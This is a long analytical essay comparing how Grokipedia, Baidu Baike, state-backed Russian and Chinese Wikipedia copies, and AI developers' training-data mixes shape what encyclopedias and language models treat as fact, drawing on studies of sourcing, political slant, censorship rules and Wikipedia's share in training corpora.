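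Rewriting is the difficult part. Suppose Grok is told to fix mistakes and add context, and an article says "Survivors say that soldiers fired first; the army disputes this." Grok has to treat the army's denial as either context or a mistake. It learned about the shooting from much the same web pages it is now supposed to correct, so any improvement has to come from better evidence found while searching, or from xAI's instructions about whom to believe. If xAI then retrained Grok on the new article, the model would be trained on its own earlier judgment as though it were a source.

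### How Grokipedia makes an article

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, about 12 percent as many as the English Wikipedia. But Triedman and Mantzarlis, who downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia's articles within three days, found that xAI had picked popular subjects. The matching Wikipedia pages drew roughly 69 percent of the English edition's views that month.

About 56 percent of the articles carried a notice saying that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, as Wikipedia's free licence requires. To measure how much had changed, Triedman and Mantzarlis cut each pair of articles into short overlapping chunks, turned each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90 on this measure, where 1 would be an exact match. Those without it averaged 0.77, and some of them were copies all the same. The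 entry on an Indian power station had no notice, yet its opening matched Wikipedia's word for word, down to the slip "Commissioned on 1996". (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial arm, and did the study independently.)

Grokipedia's articles on elected officials and controversial subjects differed from their Wikipedia versions more than its other articles did. A random sample showed that Grok had concentrated its rewriting on Wikipedia's best articles, especially biographies and pages on politics, society and history. A project meant mainly to fill gaps would presumably have started with weak articles.

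At first, nobody outside xAI could edit Grokipedia. Version 0.2, released within weeks, let readers suggest edits. According to techyes' *Grokipedia update editing mess*, a repost of a report in The Verge, a reader highlights some text, clicks "Suggest Edit" and enters a summary of the change and, optionally, sources. Grok reviews the suggestion and, if it approves, makes the change itself. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which logged the early edits, found that the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. By January 2026, Grok's own edits outnumbered those from readers.

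A Grokipedia reader whose suggestion is rejected has no talk page to argue on and no panel to appeal to. *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future* (Gildersleve, 2025) calls the site a walled garden. Wales lost an argument on Wikipedia with people he could not dismiss. xAI writes Grok's instructions and owns Grokipedia, so no group of editors or readers can overrule Musk if he wants an article changed.

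In *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia*, Harrison looks at how the site treats its owner, Musk, whose entry quoted a former SpaceX employee calling him "the best mentor I ever had". Harrison had reported in 2022 that Musk soured on Wikipedia because the first sentence about him contained the word "investor". The flattery could come from an instruction, from Grok's training or from the first-person sources that Harrison thinks Grokipedia favours. Readers cannot tell which, because xAI does not show how Grok produced the passage.

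### The months when nothing changed

Grokipedia's dependence on its owner became clear in 2026, when editing stopped. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, an investigation for Lawfare, DiResta and Robertson (2026) began with suggested edits that had been "in review" for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted the dull, well-documented fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Their suggestion joined the queue behind identical ones from other readers.

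DiResta and Robertson then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits. On the page about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 edits on 24 April, the day readers submitted them, and every later suggestion was still pending. The same was true of the biggest political entries and of a second-division football club. In all, 13,002 suggestions were unresolved. To check whether xAI was changing articles outside the queue, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

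Spam does not explain the halt, since factual corrections made up 97 percent of submissions, and the system had accepted 76.5 percent of them before the freeze. Grok's automated editors, which had made more than half of all edit requests, stopped in stages between March and mid-April, before the readers' queue did. Thirteen volunteers had submitted nearly 40,000 edits between them. xAI made no announcement. A self-described frequent contributor wrote on X that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged his complaint but could not give him a status update.

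The public log of earlier edits is also an unreliable record of how articles changed. On 14 March xAI appears to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia at once. The log ties each suggestion to a highlighted passage, and when the passages changed, many edits that Grok had accepted showed up as rejected. The Tow Center had recorded ten early edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales as approved. Nine of them now appear as rejected, even though the article seems to contain them.

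Editing has since resumed. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok was again checking some articles and processing readers' suggestions. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* for Nieman Lab, also dates the restart to late September, but calls the site "still a hot mess". An encyclopedia that now lists over six million articles went unedited for about five months because of a decision or a fault inside one company. Wikipedia's volunteers also neglect pages for years, but anyone who notices an error there can usually fix it.

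### What it cites

Grokipedia's articles are much longer than Wikipedia's and cite about twice as many sources. The two works share 57 of their 100 most-cited websites. Wikipedia's top 100 includes 40 mainstream news outlets and two academic sites, while Grokipedia's includes 29 news outlets and 19 academic sites. By this measure, xAI did reduce the dependence on the press that Musk complains about. Grokipedia also relies more than Wikipedia on social media and other sites where anyone can post.

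Triedman and Mantzarlis sorted the citations by the ratings on Wikipedia's perennial sources list.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

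Sanger and Musk would reject this measure because the list is one of the things they object to. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the test with scores that other researchers had built by combining several sets of expert ratings of news sites. Sites in the upper part of that scale received 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's. Even if the experts share the editors' outlook, as a critic could argue, that would not justify Grokipedia's citations of sites at the bottom of the scale, which include 42 to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 to the conspiracy site Infowars.

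Such citations are a tiny fraction of the total, but they can determine what an article asserts. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes her own first entry, which claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The claim was false, and its citation led to an activist who had spread it. Although Sanger dislikes Wikipedia's source ratings, he found the same weakness. In *Grokipedia*, his review of the first version, he traced several errors to bad sources and wrote that the system lacks the human judgment to second-guess a source when others contradict it. PolitiFact reviewed passages where Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia and found that the new material lacked citations or introduced misleading or opinionated claims.

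So Grok still has to rank sources after the list is abolished, and it does so without a published rule that anyone could dispute.

### Which way it leans

Musk's charge against Wikipedia has some support. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites earlier research that found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia to write more negatively about right-of-centre public figures than left-of-centre ones. The paper also tests whether Grokipedia is more neutral. Four language models, Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek, each rated both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. The scale ran from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

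Across the four models, 39 percent of ratings for Grokipedia's articles were not neutral, against 29.7 percent for Wikipedia's. Those totals depend heavily on the judge, since DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent of articles neutral and Claude only 25 percent. The models' agreement on direction is more informative. All four rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia. Grok's gap was very small, though. The average size of its bias ratings differed between the two works by 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.239 for Claude.

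Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, which might have favored Wikipedia in the comparison. When they removed the definition from the prompt and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86 percent of the ratings stayed exactly the same. But the models may have learned Wikipedia's idea of neutrality in training, and removing the definition would not correct for that.

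They compared the ratings with experts' scores of each politician's party on nine scales, such as economic policy, immigration and gay rights, to see whom each encyclopedia favours. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians of the economic right and less favourable to social liberals, while Wikipedia's favoured social liberals. On this evidence, Musk's encyclopedia is somewhat more slanted than Wikipedia, in a different direction.

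In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) offer a different explanation. They compared biographies of American politicians in February 2026 and again on 8 November, five days after the midterm elections. The November sample has 1,614 Democrats and Republicans, from Andrew Jackson to members of the current Congress.

Their method works sentence by sentence. A program called Political DEBATE estimates the probability that a sentence implies "the author of this text supports conservatives", and does the same for liberals. A biography's lean is

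lean = average P(supports conservatives) − average P(supports liberals),

and its shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's. Their example is Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who signed a law in 2019 banning abortion once a doctor can detect a heartbeat in the embryo. Wikipedia simply reports the signing, and the program gives a probability near zero that the author supports conservatives. Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the probability jumps to almost 1.

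In February, 89 percent of Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. Democratic biographies shifted by only 0.001 on average, with 53 percent shifting right. The average shift was only 0.002 across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, most of which were of people outside American politics. The November figures for the same politicians were almost identical, so the pattern persisted after the March rewrite. A cruder check that used no language model was consistent with this pattern, since phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans, but not in those of Democrats.

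This looks like favouritism towards one party until individual politicians' views come in. For the 1,022 who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos used DW-NOMINATE, a score that places members from left to right by how they voted and so doesn't depend on what anyone wrote about them. On both encyclopedias, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seems. But the line is about twice as steep on Grokipedia, with a slope of 0.437 against Wikipedia's 0.210. The gap between the two works follows

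shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology,

where negative ideology scores are liberal and positive ones conservative. A Republican at 0.5 therefore shifts right by about 0.18, and a Democrat at −0.5 shifts left by about 0.05. The shift changes direction near −0.3. Moderate Democrats move right and strongly liberal ones move left, which is how the Democratic average can come out at zero while many individual articles change.

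The ratio between the slopes stayed close to two in every check. It was 2.02 for current members of Congress and between 1.94 and 2.33 in the checks limited to a single party, to the February data, or to the articles closest in length to Wikipedia's.

Koch and Posztos also tested whether Grokipedia favoured candidates its owner backed. Musk's political committee, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 Republicans in the sample in 2024 or 2026. Their biographies shifted right by 0.172, against 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without that money. The difference is well within chance. With samples this small, the test could miss a modest extra shift, but it rules out one larger than about half the shift other Republicans received. Grok did not edit the backed candidates' articles more often during the campaign either.

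Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. That could explain the pattern in American biographies without any order from Musk. It fits less well with the finding of Vlahos and colleagues that Grokipedia is hard on social liberals, though they studied politicians from many countries and measured favour towards the person, not the author's apparent politics. Political DEBATE can't reliably separate taking a side from describing one. A biography that says more about a conservative's positions may score as conservative however fairly it describes them, which probably explains part of Wikipedia's own slope. Comparing two encyclopedias also can't establish which is closer to the truth, so someone who thinks Wikipedia understates how far apart American politicians are could accept every number and still prefer Grokipedia.

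The results weaken the claim that a privately controlled model corrects bias. An owner trying to cancel a left-wing slant would want roughly the same correction in every article, but Grokipedia's correction depends on whom the article is about.

### What Grokipedia does well

Grokipedia has two articles about Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University. One confuses him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002, and credits him with 19 years in the minor leagues. Adair found 32 errors in the other. It is 5,600 words long, compared with 700 for his Wikipedia article, and explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times.

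Adair still thinks that Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia. Wikipedia's article on him has no errors, but it gives too much space to minor events and too little to bigger ones, and it contains no criticism of his work. He argues that Grok is good at finding details on obscure web pages and can supply context and balance that overworked volunteers have not got round to adding. He proposes that Wikipedia's editors use Grok for this while keeping control of the text.

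DiResta and Robertson say that many Grokipedia articles are thorough and well structured. Triedman and Mantzarlis preferred its entry on the Canadian actress Ellen David, which summarises her roles and puts them in a table, whereas Wikipedia lists them in one very long sentence. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported at the launch that the programmer Eric S. Raymond had found a mistake in his Grokipedia entry but considered it much better than his Wikipedia one.

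These strengths come from a model's ability to process a wide range of text continuously, and they do not depend on who owns it. A volunteer community could use the same kind of model to find missing facts and let editors decide what to keep, and an owner could let outside editors overrule Grok. xAI has so far done neither, so it is hard to tell how many of Grokipedia's faults come from machine writing and how many from private control.

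### Whether anyone trains on it

The second half of Musk's June 2025 plan was to retrain Grok on the corrected text. Neither xAI nor any other developer has publicly confirmed training a model on Grokipedia. In a Lawfare conversation in August 2026, DiResta still treated it as an open question whether the site's text was entering training data. Chatbots do cite Grokipedia when they search the web, but that doesn't show they were trained on it.

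xAI has sent conflicting signals about the reuse of its encyclopedia. According to Wikipedia's article on Grokipedia, Musk wrote on launch day that the site was "fully open source" and that anyone could use it for anything. Yet PPC Land found that the site's robots.txt, a file listing pages that crawlers should avoid, allowed search engines but not AI training. It did not mention xAI's own crawler but barred eight others by name, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that of Common Crawl, whose copies of the web many developers train on.

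If every crawler obeyed, only Grokipedia's owner would train models on it. But obeying is voluntary, and developers can also get the text from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where Triedman and Mantzarlis published their nearly complete copy. The copy dates from the last days of October 2025, so it includes any errors that Grok has since corrected.

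## The case for state supervision, as with Baidu Baike

Baidu, a commercial company listed in New York and Hong Kong, controls Baike as fully as xAI controls Grokipedia and can change or lock any entry. Unlike xAI, it has to satisfy a government that supervises what encyclopedias publish. Registered users write most of Baike, which passed 30 million entries in 2025 by Baidu's count. But Chinese law holds a website responsible for what its users post, so Baidu has to police their work before a regulator does.

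*Who's the Boss?* (2013), a comparison of Chinese encyclopedias by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, calls this arrangement "distributed oversight". When an entry is missing, short or locked, an official may have demanded it, Baidu may have acted on its own to stay out of trouble, or users may have avoided the subject. Outsiders usually can't tell which, and Citizen Lab considers that uncertainty intentional.

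### How an edit reaches the page

Baike opened in April 2006, when China was already blocking Wikipedia. Associated Press' *Baidu debuts online encyclopedia* reported that Baike warned it would remove sexual material, content about terrorism and attacks on the government. That May, The Signpost wrote that Baike was not really a wiki, because moderators checked users' submissions before posting them.

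*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) describes the rules as they stood 15 years later. Editors had to register under their real names, and Baidu reviewed every edit before publishing it. Chinese Wikipedia lets editors stay anonymous and publishes their changes immediately. For entries on national leaders, other political figures, political information and the military, Baidu Baike's editors could cite only government outlets, such as the news agency Xinhua and the Communist Party's newspaper *People's Daily*.

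The sourcing rule probably shapes these entries more than the review does. Wikipedia also limits its editors to published sources, but volunteers argue in public about which ones to trust. On Baike's restricted subjects, an editor can add a claim only after an official outlet has published it. An editor who follows the rules will therefore reproduce the official account without anyone having to censor the entry.

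Baidu also rewards editors for approved edits. They earn points that they can exchange for goods ranging from snacks to fridges, and they need an approval rate above 85 percent to reach the higher ranks. Editors who care about rank therefore have a reason to avoid subjects on which reviewers might reject their edits.

CADPA's *Specification for internet encyclopedia quality* (2020) gives some idea of what Chinese reviewers look for. It is a voluntary industry standard from the China Audio-video and Digital Publishing Association, separate from Baidu's own rules. An encyclopedia starts with 100 points and loses five for a broken link, ten for a passage that is not scientific or professional enough, and all 100 if its content is not "correct". The standard defines correctness entirely by law. The encyclopedia must comply with publishing regulations and copyright, and must report certain major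 topics to the authorities. Authors have to sign their work in full, but references are optional. Wikipedia has nearly the opposite priorities, since it allows anonymous authors but requires sources.

### One subject on two encyclopedias

Suppose an editor wants to write about June 1989, when the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing. On Chinese Wikipedia, she writes the article, cites her sources and saves it, and readers can see it immediately. Other editors may cut it, dispute the death toll on the talk page or ask an administrator to lock it. Locked pages appear on a public list.

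Baidu Baike prevents editors from even starting entries on some subjects. When Yang and Roberts tried to create entries called "June Fourth Movement" and "Wu'erkaixi", the name of one of the student leaders, the site automatically returned an error. Because no draft reached a reviewer, there was no decision to appeal and no discussion for later readers to find.

Baike has entries on other sensitive subjects, but they are short. In 2013 its article on the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei ran to about 2,000 characters, compared with more than 20,000 on Chinese Wikipedia. Yet Baike's articles were longer on average in Citizen Lab's sample, at 12,679 characters compared with 8,174 for Chinese Wikipedia. Searching for "God Ai", an admiring nickname, also led to the artist's article on Wikipedia but not on Baike.

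Citizen Lab did not treat any single gap as proof of censorship. Mainland readers may have been less interested in Ai than readers abroad, and Chinese Wikipedia leans towards the interests of its many Taiwanese users. Locked pages are ambiguous too, because both encyclopedias lock articles to stop vandalism. Baike users could debate whether England had the first "bourgeois revolution" on the United Kingdom's discussion page, but Xi Jinping's discussion page returned an error. Baidu's rival Hudong was more explicit, telling some users who tried to edit its locked pages that they were not allowed to edit "sensitive entries".

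### What the block did to both encyclopedias

China has blocked Wikipedia on and off for most of the site's history. Accounts differ on when the Chinese edition became permanently unavailable. Yang and Roberts date the complete block to 19 May 2015, while the South China Morning Post, in *Baidu closes Wikipedia-like app as focus shifts to generative AI service* (2024), puts it in 2008. China extended the block to every language edition in 2019.

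A block reduces an encyclopedia's readership. Chinese Wikipedia lost around three million page views a day when it was blocked in 2015, according to research that Yang and Roberts cite. A block also reduces contributions. After an earlier block in 2005, even people outside mainland China, whom the block did not affect directly, contributed less to Chinese Wikipedia, apparently because fewer people would read their work. A smaller encyclopedia then attracts fewer readers, even among those who can still open it.

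Millions of mainland Chinese turned to Baike after China blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2015, according to Fast Company Middle East. By 2019 Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. In March 2024 its homepage drew nearly 295 million visits, compared with 67.9 million for Chinese Wikipedia's. Baike also grew because Baidu runs China's dominant search engine and puts Baike's entries at or near the top of the results. Baike's users copied many Wikipedia articles without credit, so some of Wikipedia's content still reached mainland readers after Baidu had reviewed it.

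Yang and Roberts, who tested how text from Baidu Baike and Chinese-language Wikipedia affects language software, suggest that researchers turned to Baidu Baike partly because it was much bigger. If so, China's block on Wikipedia influenced Chinese training data even without a rule about training data.

### China's rules on training text

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Developers must take their data from lawful sources, respect copyright and take effective steps to make training text more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. An earlier draft would have made them guarantee those qualities, which is impossible for anyone who trains on web pages. The Measures also require a service's output to uphold "core socialist values" and not to incite people to overthrow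 the state, damage the country's image or undermine national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment before launch.

The Measures do not specify how a developer should judge a collection of text too large for anyone to read. In February 2024 the national standards committee for cybersecurity set out a method in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*. A developer must assess each source before collecting from it and exclude it if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful under China's rules for online information. The developer then tests the collected text and the finished model.

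| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, read by people | 4,000 items chosen at random | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training text, screened by software | 10% of the total | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
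| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

These thresholds limit forbidden text but don't eliminate it. In a collection of 50 million documents, a 4 percent failure rate would leave two million that a reviewer would have rejected. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects. A developer therefore can't meet the requirements by having the model refuse everything about Chinese politics, and needs text that teaches the model acceptable answers.

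The 5 percent rule also makes reviewed text attractive, because developers who collect from an open forum have to worry about what its users wrote. Baidu has already checked Baike's entries against much the same law, so Baike is a safe choice under the requirements, though they don't oblige anyone to use it.

Wikipedia's status is less clear. A draft of the requirements from October 2023 barred training on information that the authorities had blocked on the Chinese internet. Read literally, that would exclude all of Wikipedia, but Chinese developers had been using it anyway. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues report in *YuLan* (2024) that the model of that name, which a team at Renmin University of China finished training in January 2024, learned from Wikipedia, Baidu's encyclopedia and news articles from China International Communications Group, a state publisher that presents China to foreign readers.

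In April 2025 China turned the committee's document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November. A companion standard covers the security of data for pretraining and later training. The "T" in the number means a standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but a company that needs its security assessment accepted has good reason to comply.

The state also supplies training text. In December 2023 the Cyber Security Association of China, which works under the country's internet regulator, released a Chinese corpus of over 100 million items, or about 50 billion tokens, for training language models. Much of it came from government documents and state media. Such a corpus spares developers the cost of collecting the text and the risk that an inspector will object to it. The release does not show how many developers trained on the corpus, or how often they repeated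 it during training.

### Russia's copies of Wikipedia

Russia first tried to pay for an alternative to Wikipedia. In November 2019 Vladimir Putin said it would be better to replace Wikipedia with an electronic version of the *Great Russian Encyclopedia*, and the government planned to spend nearly two billion roubles on it. Specialists wrote the articles. By 2024 the money had run out and work on the site had stalled.

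Copying Wikipedia turned out to be cheaper than writing a new encyclopedia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian courts repeatedly fined the Wikimedia Foundation for refusing to delete material about the war. That August, a group that included former Wikipedia editors opened Runiversalis, a copy meant to comply with Russian law and "traditional values". In 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, who had led the association of Wikipedia volunteers in Russia for years, launched Ruwiki. It copied some 1.9 million articles from Russian Wikipedia, which the free licence allows, and its editors then altered a small share of them, including articles on the war, to fit Russian law. Russian officials have promoted Ruwiki as a replacement for the original.

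China has a similar copy, Qiuwen Baike, which former members of a mainland Wikipedia group launched in June 2023 from the text of Chinese Wikipedia. A bot does part of the rewriting, and its documentation lists tasks such as removing "illegal references" and correcting terms related to Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Cultural Revolution.

Copying Wikipedia gives a state a large encyclopedia at once, because volunteers have already written the articles on beetles, bridges and football clubs. The state's editors need to rewrite only the articles that matter politically. Readers who find the other articles reliable may have no reason to suspect the rewritten ones.

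There is no good public evidence that the best-known Russian models, Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, were trained on Ruwiki. If a developer collected both Ruwiki and Russian Wikipedia and removed near-duplicates, the model might be trained on either site's account of the war, depending on which copy survived.

### The supporters' reasons

Supporters of state supervision argue that someone should be legally responsible for what an encyclopedia publishes. In a case reported by the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone, a Baike user in 2013 added a Cultural Revolution insult, roughly "big traitor to one's culture", to the biography of a dead composer and playwright named Zhao. His family found it in 2018 and complained. The Beijing Internet Court held Baidu liable for defamation and ordered it to apologise and pay a symbolic six yuan. If the insult had appeared on Wikipedia, the family would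 have faced a pseudonymous editor and a charity that American law largely shields from liability for what editors write.

Baidu checks edits before publication, but the insult to Zhao still stayed up for five years. Reviewers have been much less strict about facts than about politics. In 2013 China's state broadcaster said in a documentary that the Soviet operation against the Prague Spring was called "Yuri's Revenge", a name a prankster had taken from a video game and put in Baike. After a gynaecologist failed to get an error corrected in 2012, Baidu did restrict medical entries to licensed professionals.

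Social stability is the reason for state supervision that is closest to the wording of the law. Supporters of supervision hold that a false story about ethnic violence, for example, can get people hurt before a volunteer deletes it, so someone should check it before publication. They consider this especially important for a work that people use to settle arguments. Huanqiu's *打造权威知识平台,百度百科的“金律”与“法则”*, an article praising Baike on the website of the Party-run *Global Times*, describes many internet users as treating Baike as the final authority. It credits more than a thousand "authoritative" media outlets with providing the first check on what Baike accepts.

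Huanqiu also denies that Baike imposes a single opinion, and points to the entry on genetic modification technology, which explains the science and then presents the controversy. The example is fair, since supervision can leave plenty of room for attributed disagreement when the state has no stake in the answer. It does not leave that room when the state is a party to the dispute, which is when readers most need to know that another account exists.

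The last reason is independence. "There's, in fact, no reason for China to use Wikipedia," Baidu's chief scientist, William Chang, said in 2008, adding that it was natural for the country to make its own products. A government that relies on a foreign encyclopedia has little say when the editors get its history wrong. In *互联网百科知识的生产机制及其合法性建构*, Gan and Pang examine English Wikipedia's article on the Diaoyu Islands, which China claims and Japan controls as the Senkaku Islands. They find that the article leans towards Japan, that pro-Japanese editors made far more edits than pro-Chinese ones, and that Wikipedia's rules could not effectively restrain bad editing by active users. They describe Wikipedia as both a store of knowledge and a place where countries struggle and negotiate over how to tell a story.

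Gan and Pang have identified a real weakness, since Wikipedia's system works only if people on each side turn up to argue. But China's block makes it worse, because a mainland reader who thinks the article is unfair needs software to get around the block before she can object.

In early 2026 Baidu launched BaiduWiki, a version of its encyclopedia for readers abroad, with over a million Baike entries that AI tools had translated into English, Japanese, French, Spanish and Russian. Developers outside China who gather text from the open web could now collect entries written under Chinese rules even if they collect no Chinese-language text.

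### What readers cannot see

Critics of supervision object most to what it hides. A reader can doubt a biased sentence and look for another source, but a reader who has never heard of Democracy Wall, where Beijing residents put up political posters in 1978 and 1979, won't notice that Baike has no entry on it. In 2013 Citizen Lab could not find a public list of Baike's locked pages. Since 2021 Baidu has shown old versions of entries only to experienced editors with high approval rates, saying that outdated versions might confuse people.

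Omission can also make a disputed claim look settled, even if nobody inserts a falsehood. Baike's entry on the Nanjing Massacre of 1937 gave the higher death tolls that the Chinese government prefers and largely left out historians' disagreement about the number.

A supporter could fairly reply that every encyclopedia leaves things out, and that Wikipedia's editors delete articles every day. But those editors usually argue about contested deletions on pages anyone can read, and a person who disagrees can try again with better sources. Zhao's family could sue Baidu over a word it had published, but it is hard to see how anyone in China could sue over an article that Baidu never allowed.

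The same problem affects training, because a missing entry adds no text to show a model trained on Baike that anything is absent, although its other training data may cover the subject. Inspectors following China's sampling rules would not catch the gap. They count unacceptable items among those present, so a collection that never mentioned June 1989 could pass with a perfect score. Citizen Lab found Baike's gaps by comparing it with Chinese Wikipedia, which mainland readers can open only by getting around the block.

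## The case that developers' training choices matter most

A gap in Baike does less harm to a model that also trains on Chinese Wikipedia, and the developer decides whether to train on both. Some people therefore think that developers have more say over what models treat as fact than any editor, owner or government. An editor can change a sentence in one encyclopedia, but a developer chooses whether to train on that encyclopedia at all, which copy to use, how often to repeat it and what to mix it with, and later teaches the model how to answer questions about the topics it covers. If these choices matter this much, they should at least vary between developers, and published training records show that they do.

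### From a share to a number of passes

Developers usually report an encyclopedia's mixing ratio. By itself this doesn't tell you how often the model trained on each article, which also depends on how long training lasted and how big the encyclopedia was:

passes = mixing ratio × training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

OpenAI drew 3 percent of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, or about 9 billion, from Wikipedia, according to its 2020 paper on the model. Its copy of Wikipedia held about 3 billion tokens, so it trained on that copy roughly three times (the paper reports 3.4, and the difference comes from rounding). It made only 0.44 of a pass through its web crawl, leaving more than half unused. Meta drew 4.5 percent of 1.4 trillion tokens from Wikipedia and made 2.45 passes through it, according to its 2023 paper on the first LLaMA models. That implies a copy of about 26 billion tokens,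 much larger than OpenAI's because Meta included 20 languages.

The claim that developers upweight Wikipedia often rests on these two papers, but they are old, and the amount of usable web text has grown a great deal since. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the 3.9-trillion-token pretraining mix for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. That is just under 0.1 percent, and the smallest of the three main models was trained on one pass through the mix.

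For mid-training, by contrast, Walsh and colleagues prepared mixes of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens, in which encyclopedic text made up 7.11, 3.57 and 4.86 percent respectively. The share roughly halves between the first two because the same 3.7 billion tokens of encyclopedic text went into a mix twice the size. In the largest mix they repeated that text four times, bringing it to 14.8 billion tokens, or a little under 5 percent.

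Ettinger and colleagues had 3.69 billion tokens of encyclopedic text available for Olmo 3 and used 2.51 billion of them, about 70 percent, in pretraining. Those tokens came from 4.24 million of the 6.67 million available pages, so pretraining left out roughly a third of the pages. The mid-training mix contains no plain Wikipedia articles. Questions and answers that a model generated from Wikipedia passages make up 3 percent of it, and similar material generated from Reddit threads makes up 5.9 percent.

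| Model and stage | Encyclopedia's share | Passes over the encyclopedia | Passes over the web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3% | 3.4 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA | 4.5% | 2.45 | 1.1 |
| YuLan (Wikipedia and Baidu Baike) | 3.2% | 3 | 1 |
| OLMo 2 (smallest main model), pretraining | 0.09% | 1 | 1 |
| OLMo 2, 50-billion-token mid-training mix | 7.11% | 1 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 2, 100-billion-token mid-training mix | 3.57% | 1 | 0.07 |
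| OLMo 2, 300-billion-token mid-training mix | 4.86% | 4 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 0.04% | 0.7 | 0.55 |

Not every training mix upweights Wikipedia. Encyclopedic text was 0.040 percent of the tokens Ettinger and colleagues had available for pretraining and 0.042 percent of the tokens they used. They upweighted other sources, making about 2.4 passes over scientific papers from arXiv, three over computer code and 4.5 over web pages about mathematics. They also allowed up to seven passes over the web pages their quality filter scored highest. A page that reads like a good chatbot answer could therefore count about ten times as much as the average Wikipedia article.

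They reasoned that a small source, however good, may have little effect in a stage this long and is better saved for mid-training. The arithmetic supports this. They would have needed 178 billion tokens of Wikipedia, or 48 passes over it, to give it the 3 percent share it had in GPT-3's training data. Their limit of seven passes would have kept its share to about 0.4 percent at most.

A defender of the common claim could reply that the comparison should start with the raw crawl, before any filtering. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents and threw out nearly 99 percent of them as duplicates, spam, non-English text or low-quality writing, whereas Wikipedia's pages only had to be longer than 25 words. By that comparison, Wikipedia still gets special treatment. Between GPT-3 and Olmo 3, its share fell by a factor of about 70, but the number of passes over it fell only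 by a factor of five. Which of those numbers matters more depends on how models learn from repetition.

### What the closed labs publish

The makers of the most widely used chatbots have not published enough for anyone to do this arithmetic. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) omits how the company built its dataset, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists kinds of data, including public web pages, licensed data, material from paid contractors, conversations from users who opted in and text that Anthropic generated itself. Neither document gives a share for Wikipedia. Meta lets anyone download its Llama 3 models, but its 2024 paper on them gives only broad proportions, such as about half for general knowledge and a quarter for mathematics and reasoning. Under the European Commission's template for public summaries of training data, issued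 in July 2025, developers are asked to name large datasets and the most heavily scraped websites but need not give mixing ratios.

Outsiders can try to infer from a model what it was trained on. A membership inference test estimates whether a given text was in the training data, usually from how confidently the model predicts it. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 such tests on OLMo 2, where the right answers are known. The best test had a 0.68 chance of ranking a text from the training data above one from outside it, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. They had to leave out Wikipedia because they could find no comparable Wikipedia text that OLMo 2 had not trained on. Even a reliable test would show only whether an article was in the training data, and it would be hard to tell from the result whether the developer had used the article once or ten times.

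People who think developers hold the most power also object to the secrecy of their training choices. Anyone can look up who changed the first sentence of Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article and read the argument about it, but developers don't have to disclose or defend how heavily they weighted Wikipedia in a commercial model's training data.

### Baidu Baike in Chinese training sets

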